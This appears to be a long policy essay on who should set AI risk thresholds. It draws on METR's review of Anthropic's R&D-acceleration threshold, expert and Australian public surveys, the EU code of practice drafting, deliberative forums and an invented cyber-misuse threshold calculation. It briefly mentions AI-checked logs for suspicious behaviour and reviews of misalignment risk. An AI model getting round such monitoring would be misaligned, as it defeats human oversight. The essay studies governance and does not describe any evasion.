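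METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the review, thought the evidence showed that Anthropic was past the threshold by November. Her view is compatible with theirs because it also covers the months after July.

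### What METR could and could not publish

METR published its wider findings on the same day, after examining Anthropic's records from 12 August to 29 October. It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal measurements of training, and interviewed staff. It did not request or get hands-on access to the unreleased models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests and redact non-public information, but METR controlled its methods and conclusions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a separate review of another part of the August report, was written under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication, though Anthropic redacted nothing.

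METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was able to state its main conclusion, that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, and support it with scores on a broad index of capabilities that included internal models. It could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

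Most of the evidence that METR found most informative stayed secret. The secret evidence included forecasts of how future models would perform, an analysis of what might slow progress, and METR's reasons for thinking that AI itself caused most of the recent acceleration. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR added that much of the secret evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain how to combine it.

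The public therefore learned the verdict, which Scripps News reported that day in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), but had to trust METR on the most disputed step, which was judging whether the doubling comes from AI or from more staff and computing power. Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold depends on that judgment, and neither a second group of experts nor a citizens' panel could have checked METR's reasoning.

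### Met on expectation

Five days later Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, in a securities filing made as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Zinner compared successive versions of the filing. On 26 October the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had determined that the threshold was met, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

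The day before, the company had released documentation for a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2. It judged that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements can both be true, because one is about a model and the other is about where the research is heading.

Judging by expectation gives a company time to act. Benchmark scores reflect research it has already done, so if it waits for them to show a doubling, it will act too late. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check than measurements. Anthropic has not said which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects or when, and its forecasts were among the material that METR could not describe.

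The consequences of reaching the threshold are also unclear. The policy requires outside review of reports on a model that has crossed it, but Anthropic has not said that any model has. Its promise to delay development covers models it "will imminently develop", so it might apply, but only if Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors. For this threshold, the company planned ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development that AI systems would check for suspicious behaviour, and systematic assessments of whether its models have harmful tendencies. Three years after publishing its first policy, Anthropic had reached the threshold it found hardest to define, but it had not said what would change and told investors that it was still evaluating the implications.

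### Should companies set the level?

Much of this history supports letting companies set their own thresholds. Only Anthropic had the data. METR, a specialist evaluator with unusual access, took eleven weeks to form a view and was still very uncertain. Anthropic also corrected an ambiguous threshold within about five weeks of publishing it, whereas EPA took almost 13 years to finish the second stage of its drinking water limits. Some of the evidence is also dangerous to publish. Details of how a company speeds up its research could help rivals with weaker safeguards, and details of a model's skill with pathogens could help an attacker.

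These advantages apply mostly to the analysis. Knowing how fast its models improve doesn't give Anthropic special authority to decide how fast is too fast for everyone else. Speed also has a drawback, because a company that can fix a threshold in five weeks can loosen one just as quickly. And the need for secrecy would justify giving a regulator or an evaluator confidential access as much as it justifies keeping the decision inside the company.

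The main objection is conflict of interest. The company writes the threshold, collects the evidence and interprets both, and it avoids delay and expense if it finds its model below the threshold. Critics point to Anthropic's February rewrite of its policy. One blog post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accused the company of abandoning many commitments and asked whether it had benefited from people who relied on them. An insider defended the rewrite in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had said it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. That is a fair answer to the charge of deceit, but it does little for anyone who wanted a limit that would hold under commercial pressure, since the company itself decides when the pressure has become too great.

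The November filing is some evidence against the objection. A company that only wanted to avoid its own rules would be unlikely to declare that it had met the threshold while many of its researchers still had doubts. Anthropic also logs its changes with reasons, which Stelling and colleagues found that other companies often failed to do. But the declaration did Anthropic little harm, because it had dropped its pledge to pause nine months earlier, and investors might even welcome news that its research was accelerating. A much better test would be how a company behaves when its threshold would force it to stop selling a product, but none of the published cases provides one.

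Anthropic agrees with its critics about the remedy. It writes in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. It would like governments to harmonise their rules, and thinks standards bodies or auditors could do some of this sooner. Under all of these arrangements, experts would judge other experts. Such review would have improved the estimate of 1.97 in the dispute over AI research, but nobody in that dispute represented the people who would live with the results. Those people did not need the redacted data to have a view on whether steady progress that depends heavily on AI should count as a warning, or on what a company should do once it expects to cross the threshold.

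## What surveys and public deliberations on AI risk have found

One survey asked AI experts who should set thresholds and on what basis, and another asked Australians how much catastrophic risk they would accept. The European Union, a nonprofit working with OpenAI, and a Stanford University laboratory have also brought people together to discuss rules for AI. Nobody seems to have asked a sample of the public the narrower question of whether steady progress that depends heavily on AI should count as a warning.

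### What 166 experts said about setting thresholds

The expert survey was a joint project of GovAI, the University of Oxford and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. In September and October 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues invited 379 people, of whom 166 took part and 116 finished (*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, 2025). About 70 per cent of those invited belonged to the OECD's network of AI advisers, and the rest were AI researchers from outside it. Participants rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

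| Question | Proposal | Average agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who should set thresholds? | Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| | Governments and companies together | −0.03 |
| | Governments alone | −0.42 |
| | Companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| | Companies alone | −1.43 |
| What should risk thresholds rest on? | Expert opinion | 0.63 |
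| | Limits in other industries | 0.61 |
| | Cost-benefit analysis | 0.59 |
| | Risks that people accept in everyday life | −0.02 |

The experts rejected companies setting thresholds alone more firmly than anything else in the survey. They were neutral about governments and companies sharing the task. The survey's example was governments setting outer bounds and companies setting individual thresholds, which is roughly how the EU's code of practice works now.

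The support for panels is easy to overstate because the statement named almost everyone a respondent might want to include and did not specify who would decide if the panel split. The statement also went further than the National Research Council's 1996 committee, which wanted participants to inform officials' decisions but not make them.

On the second question, the experts were lukewarm about every basis for a risk threshold. A score of 0.6 lies between "neither agree nor disagree" and "somewhat agree". They mildly favoured using limits from other industries, but also agreed, with a score of 0.82, that those limits might not suit AI.

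The lowest score, −0.02, went to a statement about the levels of risk people seem to accept when they drive or do other common things. Schuett and colleagues shortened this to "people's preferences" in their summary chart, which makes the score look like a judgment on public values in general. The statement described Chauncey Starr's method, which fits AI badly. The survey included no statement about basing a threshold on what people say they would accept, or on what they conclude after discussion, so it provides no evidence that experts oppose either.

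On a separate question about whose input should go into thresholds, research institutions scored highest at 1.43, followed by civil society at 1.28, intergovernmental bodies at 1.19, AI companies at 1.12, the people most affected at 1.04 and the public at 0.66. Some respondents wrote that lay people often lack the technical knowledge to give useful input, which is also the usual objection to public participation in environmental decisions. The gap between "affected people" and "the public" is odd for the worst AI risks, because a pandemic or a large cyberattack could affect anybody. Respondents may have been thinking of specific groups, such as the marginalised communities that much of the literature on AI harms discusses.

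Experts supported something close to the British nuclear scheme, with a ceiling above which risk is unacceptable (1.25), a lower level at which no further safeguards are needed (0.91), and a duty in between to keep adding safeguards unless the cost is grossly disproportionate (0.90). But they were evenly balanced on whether crossing a risk threshold should automatically block a release, because current risk estimates are unreliable. They preferred that it lead to closer scrutiny (1.49). Koessler and colleagues, including Schuett, had recommended much the same.

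Respondents from companies, about a fifth of those who gave their sector, differed from the others in ways that matter when choosing the members of any panel. They were neutral on whether capability thresholds should follow from risk thresholds (−0.08), while the others supported this (0.70). They were also less supportive of telling an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold (0.50 versus 1.33).

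The researchers also ran a public consultation, which might have balanced the expert sample, but its 45 participants were more a second group of specialists than a sample of the public. The named participants included Yoshua Bengio and other well-known AI researchers, and the group recommended 79 publications and other resources, 37 of them academic papers. Twelve participants stressed the need for expert assessment, and eight stressed the need for public consultation.

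Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask respondents whether thresholds were the right tool, and that the survey may have suggested they were. Some respondents raised the question anyway in their written comments. Paul Stern had wanted scientists and the public to discuss it.

### How much risk Australians said they would accept

In 2025, 933 Australians answered questions about acceptable risk in the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA). *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 94 per cent expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, uses the survey to argue against an official recommendation to regulate AI only as a last resort. Only 23 per cent of respondents trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe, and 74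 per cent worried more about too little regulation than too much.

SARA respondents also weighed safety against benefits. Eighty per cent would support a ten-year delay in advanced AI if it cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 to 0.5 per cent, and a majority would support a 50-year delay. Half would refuse a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe even in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

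An official setting a risk limit could find support in this survey's answers for figures that differ several hundredfold. Aviation kills about 150 people a year by Noetel's figure. If a catastrophe means the death of a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, AI would have the same expected toll at a yearly chance of catastrophe of 1 in 5 million, or about 1 in 70,000 over the 75 years to 2100. The delay that most people supported would still leave a risk of 1 in 200, about 350 times higher if it covers the same period. The other half of the sample, who did not refuse the 1 per cent, may be willing to accept even more risk. These answers can be consistent, since someone can want airline-level safety and also welcome a large improvement that falls short of it.

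People may also have understood "safety" in different ways. Someone who wants an AI system as safe as an airliner may be thinking of a self-driving car or a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, while the catastrophe questions concern something much less familiar. In an online discussion of the 2024 round, *Australians are concerned about AI risks*, a team member said they did not know whether clearer trade-offs would have changed the answers. They also thought most people were poorly calibrated for probabilities between 0.001 and 10 per cent, the range where an AI risk threshold would probably fall.

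### Is AI 4,000 times riskier than flying?

Noetel's main claim is that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than commercial flight, or 30,000 times by AI experts' estimates. The university repeated it in *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026). The article doesn't explain how the 4,000 figure was calculated, but its image of five airliners crashing every day suggests a baseline of 150 flight deaths a year. Multiplying that by 4,000 gives 600,000 deaths a year, or about five large airliners a day.

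The likely source is a forecasting tournament held in 2022. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-range predictions, gave a 2.13 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. They put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 0.38 per cent. Counting 8 billion deaths for extinction and 800 million for a lesser catastrophe gives

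0.0038 × 8 billion + (0.0213 − 0.0038) × 800 million ≈ 44 million expected deaths.

Spread over 75 years, this is about 590,000 a year, almost 4,000 times aviation's 150. The same calculation for the tournament's domain experts, who put extinction at 3 per cent and catastrophe at 12 per cent, gives about 28,000 times, close to the second figure. So the numbers probably come from a real calculation, but it depends on several choices that are missing from the headline.

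Noetel compares a risk per flight, 1 in 30 million, with forecasts of AI risk for the rest of the century, so the two figures are in different units. Total deaths per year would put both in the same unit, but would compare a hazard that only passengers choose with one that everybody bears. For a person who takes four flights a year, the yearly risk of dying in one is about 1 in 7.5 million. The superforecasters' estimates imply that the average person's yearly risk from AI is about 1 in 13,500, some 550 times higher.

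That risk is slightly below the 1 in 10,000 that Britain's safety regulator set as the maximum for a member of the public near a large industrial plant. Yet no nuclear regulator would accept a plant with a yearly chance of about 1 in 3,500 of killing 800 million people. Limits on each person's risk work badly for disasters that kill many people at once, so some countries also set stricter limits for large accidents. An AI threshold would need this second kind of limit.

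The time span matters even more. Noetel writes that Australians "currently" face this level of risk, but the figure is an average to 2100, and the superforecasters expected most of the danger to come later. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01 per cent. Newer near-term forecasts are higher. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked a panel of experts in May and June 2026 for the chance of a catastrophe of the same size under different rates of AI progress. The table converts each forecast into expected deaths per year, assuming a catastrophe kills exactly 800 million people, and divides the result by 150.

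| Forecasters | Chance by 2030 | Multiple of aviation deaths | Chance by 2100 | Multiple of aviation deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 70 | 2.13% | 1,500 |
| Domain experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 2,300 | 12% | 8,500 |
| Experts, 2026, slow progress | 0.08% | 950 | 2% | 1,400 |
| Experts, 2026, rapid progress | 1% | 12,000 | 10% | 7,100 |

Every row supports Noetel's basic point that informed forecasters think AI is far more dangerous than flying. The gap ranges from 70 to 12,000 times, so "4,000" is much too exact. A separate allowance for extinction would raise all the multiples.

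Noetel attributes the range of 2 to 12 per cent to people with proven records in prediction tournaments. According to the organisers' *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, only the superforecasters had such a record, and it covered short time horizons. The 12 per cent came from domain experts chosen for their knowledge. The aviation figure comes from counting deaths, whereas nobody has a record of predicting catastrophes 75 years ahead.

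Other expert estimates are hard to compare with these. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 study whose authors include SARA researchers, asked more than 270 experts about 24 areas of AI risk. In 18 of them, the average estimate of the chance of catastrophe within five years was at least 10 per cent. The areas include inequality, energy use and the concentration of power, so a catastrophe in this study clearly need not kill a tenth of humanity. If a limit on "catastrophic risk" doesn't define the term, the same situation could be far above the limit according to one study and far below it according to another.

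The public gives lower estimates of AI risk than experts do. In the 2026 forecasts, the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters said 70 per cent and members of the public 35 per cent. If Australians resemble that panel, they want very strict limits even though they don't expect such an event, which is a good reason to ask people about the acceptable level of risk separately from the current level. Surveys can do this at little expense, but they don't let respondents learn what a limit of 1 in 70,000 would require giving up and then change their minds.

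### How the EU wrote its code of practice

The drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2024 and 2025 is the largest process so far in which outsiders worked on rules about AI thresholds. The AI Act treated participants unequally. According to MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*, the EU's AI Office could invite model providers to take part in drawing up the code, while civil society, academics and others "may support the process".

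Almost 1,000 people attended the online opening meeting for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (European Commission, *Kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice took place online*, 2024). Only those who had signed up by 25 August 2024 could attend. They included model developers, firms that build on the models, campaigners and academics. Thirteen independent experts appointed by the Commission chaired four working groups and wrote the code. One group covered transparency and copyright, and the others covered how to assess serious risks, how to reduce them technically and how companies should govern them.

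The European Commission planned three rounds of drafting for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, each with a meeting of every working group and two weeks for written comments. The first draft, in November 2024, drew on a public consultation and a workshop for model providers, according to *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*. Participants then questioned the chairs and answered the chairs' questions through interactive polls. The chairs also received 354 written submissions, according to the Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and had a new draft ready in December. A third draft followed in March 2025, with comments due by 30 March, and the final code followed in July.

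This schedule had features that the successful environmental cases shared and the Common Sense Initiative lacked. The companies' legal duties would begin in August 2025 with or without an agreed code, so there was a real decision and a deadline. Companies had a reason to take part, since signing would make it easier to show compliance. The chairs did not need unanimity, so no participant could block the text.

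But the process was too large for much deliberation. If the participants had divided evenly, each working group would have had about 250 members, and each member would have had less than half a minute to speak in a two-hour meeting. The 354 submissions averaged about 27 per chair or vice-chair. For most participants, the process was a consultation on successive drafts, which was better than a single comment period because they could see whether the text had changed.

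Campaigners' main complaint was that the large companies had a second way to influence the EU's AI code of practice. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, investigated the drafting with the German organisation LobbyControl. They concluded that technology companies had "structural advantages" and had used them to weaken the rules (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, Euronews). Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and a threat to AI innovation in Europe. The US government also wrote to the European Commission to object to the code. Civil society groups could often respond only with emojis on an online platform, according to CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code*.

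More complaints came as the text neared completion. In June, Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that Corporate Europe Observatory planned to complain to the EU's Ombudsman that consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest. At the end of that month, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access at the final stage. In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, the human rights organisation WITNESS welcomed parts of the final text but criticised a "closed-doors process conducted with industry".

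There is a reasonable case for the extra meetings, because developers know their models better than anyone else and a code that none of them signed would have achieved little. EPA faced the same problem in its first drinking water negotiation and confined the chlorine industry to the technical group, where other experts could dispute its evidence. The EU's working groups also let others dispute the companies' evidence, but the EU gave the companies private sessions as well. It could have kept the benefit of those sessions and avoided some of the suspicion by publishing what each company asked for and what changed as a result.

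How much the companies gained is harder to judge. The critics were campaigners with a position to defend, and a draft can change after lobbying because the lobbyist was right. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, said in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* that model providers had "obtained important concessions", but that he and his allies had secured provisions on fundamental rights and copyright.

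By the 1996 criteria, the process did well at including a wide range of organised interests but poorly at satisfying them that they had a fair hearing. Residents not represented by an organisation had almost no part in it. The process also did not settle how much risk is acceptable, which is the question that matters most for thresholds. The final code requires companies to set and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk, and hardly any of the thousand people who helped decide on this requirement will have a say in those criteria.

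### A risk assembly with OpenAI

*Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), by the US nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, describes an online process in which 1,000 Americans, representative by age, gender, income and region, took part over two weeks in June 2023. OpenAI agreed to be a "committed audience", meaning it would attend a discussion and respond to the results.

Participants saw two statements at a time about what it would take to make AI safe for the public, and chose the one they preferred. The organisers wrote 92 statements and participants added 44, including the five most popular. The most popular statement was that people should fully understand what AI models are and should not rely too much on something they do not understand. The second most popular was that there should be enough regulation, and the least popular was that regulations should be removed.

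The organisers framed the exercise around which risks to test models for, but participants cared more about how AI in general would be controlled. When the organisers sorted the statements into 15 categories, oversight, public understanding and governance ranked above every specific danger, including misuse and loss of control to advanced AI. The same mismatch had appeared in the dispute over Yucca Mountain.

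The organisers could adapt to this, and several of their recommendations went beyond testing. But their rules removed statements they could not act on, and they gave as an example a participant's view that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL". Carolyn Raffensperger had complained that risk assessment excludes the option of not going ahead, and here the moderators excluded it explicitly. Participants never got to vote on the statement, so we don't know how much support it would have had.

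Six participants then joined a discussion with OpenAI. One, who used ChatGPT daily, said people had stopped memorising their surroundings because of satellite navigation, and that she was falling into "that same trap" with ChatGPT. Another feared that AI would come to make better decisions than people, and that governments and others would then rely on it and people would lose control over their lives. This is close to the worry about dependence that Anthropic set aside when it reworded its threshold in July 2026.

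In its reply, OpenAI agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation and clearer explanation. Otherwise, it mostly listed work already under way, such as its grants for democratic input and its network of outside testers, and promised to support research in line with the recommendations. It named no changes to products or policies and no dates. Its first safety framework, published two months after the report, tracked cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy, but not overreliance. OpenAI may have had good reasons to leave a gradual social harm out of a policy about catastrophes, but it did not explain them to the participants who had ranked overreliance first.

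The assembly met the criterion of broad participation better than the EU did, because its sample resembled the population, but it hardly met the other criteria. Most participants never spoke to one another or heard any evidence, so the result was closer to a survey than a deliberation. The six who did talk were among the first to volunteer, and the organisers chose them after checking that they were seriously interested. The Collective Intelligence Project concluded that people can take part in complex decisions about frontier AI. Six keen volunteers are weak evidence for that, although they added reasons and experiences that the votes could not show.

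### Stanford's forums and citizens' assemblies

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which James Fishkin directs, has applied his method of deliberative polling to AI. In October 2023 it held a forum with Meta for about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. They discussed how chatbots should behave, including whether a chatbot may act like a human or use past conversations. Most participants would allow both if users knew about it. Later forums, including one with several companies, discussed AI agents, which carry out tasks for users.

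In one respect, these forums came closer to the 1996 ideal than the code or the risk assembly did, because random samples heard balanced material and questioned experts before giving their opinions. They also show that a company will pay for such an exercise. However, the subject was product design, where a company can adopt the public's preference without giving up much, and the companies had agreed to the questions. Asking a similar sample how much pandemic risk it would accept from the same company's next model would be a much harder test of the method and of the company's commitment.

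No citizens' assembly in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tried to agree on a limit for catastrophic AI risk. Assemblies and panels on AI have mostly produced general principles or advice about particular uses. There is therefore no direct evidence on whether residents chosen by lot can agree on such a limit, or how much their answer would depend on the briefing. Kestin and Soares surveyed a Harvard audience and found that newcomers' views shifted most after one speaker's talk, which gives some reason to expect that the briefing would matter.

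### Dividing the work between assemblies and experts

A 2026 proposal avoids some of these difficulties by dividing AI governance into four tasks and giving assemblies only part of the work. An assembly is well suited to stating what a society values and how much risk it will accept for those things, because this takes time and moral judgement more than technical skill. The model is the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, whose members turned a long-term emissions target into concrete policies while discussing what burdens were fair.

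An assembly is badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, such as a model that has behaved dangerously. The work requires speed and specialised knowledge, and sharing the details with a large group could itself be dangerous. The third task, responding to an emergency, also requires speed, but urgency should not give officials unlimited power. An assembly could therefore meet beforehand to set limits on what officials may do. Afterwards it could take on the fourth task and review whether the institutions had kept to those limits.

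This division fits much of the evidence. Under it, people make value judgements, as the 1996 committee asked them to, but take no part in work like METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic's records. The review would also give a company or regulator a reason to take the first stage seriously, which neither OpenAI's reply nor the EU's process provided. The French example is a warning, since President Macron promised to pass on the convention's proposals unfiltered but his government dropped or weakened many of them.

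A strict version would bring back the problem that the committee criticised in the Red Book. Some value questions arise only after a threshold is in use, as Anthropic's question about flat progress did. An assembly that had stated its values a year earlier would probably not have considered the case, and a review a year later would come after the company had made the choice. The experts doing the diagnosis would need a way to send such questions back to the assembly, or to a smaller standing group of its members, within weeks.

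The review also depends on access to evidence. An assembly that received only the public version of a review like METR's could judge whether the company had followed its procedure but not whether its conclusion was reasonable. The assembly could instead choose its own technical adviser, who would have the same confidential access as METR and answer a list of the assembly's questions in public. EPA paid for similar advisers in the drinking water negotiation.

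## One AI threshold taken through the process

No regulator or company appears to have set an AI threshold using the method the National Research Council proposed in 1996, so this section shows how the steps would fit together using an example with an invented regulator, AI model and figures. Suppose a government asks the regulator to limit how much new AI models may help cybercriminals.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with few technical skills who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to attack 17 organisations in a month, with ransom demands of up to $500,000. Most of the company thresholds it compares describe such help to attackers only in words, such as Google's "additional expected harm at severe scale". The small developer Magic came closer to a number, with a threshold at which a model cuts an expert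 attacker's costs at least tenfold. Jackson and colleagues want quantitative thresholds so that people can tell when a model is getting close to one.

### A first limit in dollars

The regulator's staff start with a simple formula:

added yearly loss = attempts per year × added chance of success × loss per success

The added chance of success is the success rate of attacks with the model's help minus the rate without it, in percentage points. Koessler and colleagues recommend absolute figures like this one, since a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than the same percentage rise in deaths from shark attacks. The staff estimate 500 serious attempts a year, an added chance of 0.5 percentage points and a loss of $40 million per success. On these estimates, the model would cause 2.5 extra successful attacks and $100 million in extra losses a year.

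Whether the model is acceptable depends on more than that figure, so the regulator brings together the developer, insurers, security firms, the police and business owners. Some may want no such models at all, and the regulator should hear their argument before anyone proposes a number. Suppose the participants decide that the model's benefits, including its help to programmers who fix security flaws, justify an added loss of up to $150 million a year. Dividing $150 million by 500 attempts and then by $40 million gives a maximum added chance of 0.75 percentage points. The model is within that limit, so it passes.

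An insurer then objects that the $40 million figure omits customers' losses while a victim's systems are down, and that the true loss could be $80 million. If so, the same limit allows only 0.375 points and the model fails, although neither the model nor the participants' tolerance has changed. The analysts can check the insurer's claims records, which is a better way to settle the question than a vote.

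### What the hospitals would ask

At the next meeting, a hospital manager asks what happens when criminals lock a hospital's computers. Ambulances go elsewhere, surgeons cancel operations, and some patients may die. The staff had counted only money, an easy choice for analysts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which presents the most detailed published risk models of AI-assisted cybercrime, also expresses all harm in dollars for simplicity, while noting that attacks on critical infrastructure can kill people.

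The analysts report back that 50 of the 500 attempts are against hospitals and that each success leads to two deaths on average. The participants settle on a separate limit of 0.25 expected deaths a year, or one extra death every four years. There is a precedent for protecting hospitals separately. According to Koessler and colleagues, American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter risk thresholds for vulnerable groups in places such as schools, hospitals and prisons.

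| Limit | Attempts per year | Harm per success | Largest added chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $150 million a year | 500 | $40 million | 0.75 points |
| $150 million a year, with higher losses | 500 | $80 million | 0.375 points |
| 0.25 expected deaths a year | 50 | 2 deaths | 0.25 points |

The hospital limit is the strictest of these, so it now sets the threshold. At 0.5 points the model would cause 0.5 expected deaths a year, twice what the participants accept. A hospital manager's question has cut the permitted help to a third of the first figure, though nobody has learned anything new about the model. In Tacoma, residents' worries about arsenic in the soil had no such effect, because EPA had already decided what its analysis would cover.

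The average of two deaths also raises questions that the analysts can't answer alone. It could mean two deaths in every successful attack, or 200 deaths in one attack out of a hundred, which many people would consider worse. The participants also have to decide which deaths count. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a threshold could cover only harms that result directly from a system's development, release or use, including what malicious users do with it, but they warn that these harms can be hard to separate from indirect ones. For example, it is hard to classify the death of a patient in an ambulance on the way to a more distant hospital.

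Somebody might then propose giving hospitals' security teams the model a few weeks before its release, so that they can find and fix weaknesses. Large hospitals would benefit, but small ones without security staff would not. If half the attempts are against each kind, and the model lowers the chance of success by 0.2 points at large hospitals and raises it by 0.7 at small ones, the average increase is exactly 0.25 points. The model would meet the limit, while patients at small hospitals would bear nearly three times the average added risk. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission shrank the area over which it averaged cancer risk to avoid hiding a high local risk.

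### Victims in other countries

Nuclear regulators could draw a circle around a plant because they knew roughly where an accident would do harm. Koessler and colleagues think an AI threshold may need to cover harm anywhere in the world, since companies sell their models globally and attackers can reach any system connected to the internet.

The permitted added chance depends heavily on which territory the regulator counts. If the 500 attempts are only those in the regulator's own country and there are 1,500 more elsewhere, applying the same $150 million limit worldwide reduces the permitted added chance from 0.75 to 0.19 points. With 200 hospital attempts instead of 50, the hospital limit allows only 0.06 points. The regulator could instead raise both limits fourfold, which would leave the permitted chance unchanged. But this assumes that people abroad accept the same odds for the same benefits,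 and nobody has asked them. Counting in dollars can also understate harm, because an attack that closes a clinic in a poor country may cost little money.

The best available remedy is to count victims everywhere and to invite hospital and consumer organisations from other countries to take part. Counting is feasible, and a large market can influence companies abroad, as the EU did when American companies signed its code of practice. Representation is weaker because a regulator answers to its own government, whose voters would bear the burden of strict rules that mostly protect foreigners. The regulator also has no power over a developer that doesn't operate in its territory. Regulators in several countries could reduce this problem by accepting one another's test results and then agreeing on a common limit, but a country that stayed out could still host the model that criminals use. Inviting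 foreign participants is worthwhile for the information they bring, but it gives people abroad much less protection than the residents near Fernald had.

### How far to trust the estimates

Murray and colleagues, several of whom work at SaferAI, built nine risk models of attacks ranging from amateur phishing to state espionage. Each risk model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each attacker makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. The researchers first estimated these factors assuming attackers get no real help from AI. They then asked how the factors would change if attackers had an AI model able to solve particular tasks from two public hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench.

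Nine cybersecurity experts made the estimates for ransomware attacks on small firms. They gave a best guess, a highest and a lowest plausible value, and their confidence in that range, then discussed their differences in a workshop and estimated again. A single risk model required 50 estimates from each expert and could take weeks or months, so the researchers also had a language model play five different experts. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower, by up to 70 per cent. When the estimates were multiplied together, the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large with the human estimates as with the simulated ones.

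In the invented example, a tenfold error in either direction would put the added loss anywhere from $10 million to $1 billion, and the $150 million limit is well inside that range. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. They published the numbers so that experts could see precisely where they disagree.

Their work also exposes a flaw in the regulator's formula, which includes AI's effect only on the chance of success. In the nine models, no single factor explained most of the increase, and AI could also bring in more attackers. Suppose 2 per cent of attacks succeed without AI and 2.5 per cent with it. If easier attacks raise the number of attempts from 500 to 600 a year, successful attacks rise from 10 to 15 instead of 12.5, and the added loss doubles to $200 million. The hospital limit is even more sensitive to the number of attempts. If attempts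 on hospitals rise from 50 to 60 a year, expected deaths rise from 2.0 to 2.4 even if the chance of success stays the same, an increase of 0.4, which is above the limit of 0.25.

Environmental regulators had weak estimates too. EPA's estimate of cancers from arsenic fell sixfold while the agency was working on the Tacoma rule. But regulators could measure emissions, and they did not face criminals who adapt to new rules. Murray and colleagues also had little data, because attackers rarely reveal their failures and victims sometimes keep quiet to protect their reputations. Other industries' methods are only a partial guide. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, points out that nuclear engineers can specify in advance how a plant might fail, while general-purpose AI operates in open-ended settings. It found no consensus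 on what counts as state of the art in AI risk modelling, although the EU's code requires companies to use state-of-the-art methods.

A sensible remedy is to calculate the result under every estimate that a serious participant defends. If the model passes under all of them, the developer may release it, and if it fails under all of them, the developer must add safeguards. If it passes under some and fails under others, it counts as failing until the analysts have better data on the disputed quantity. Hospitals and insurers could supply some of that data by confidentially reporting attacks, including failed ones, to the regulator.

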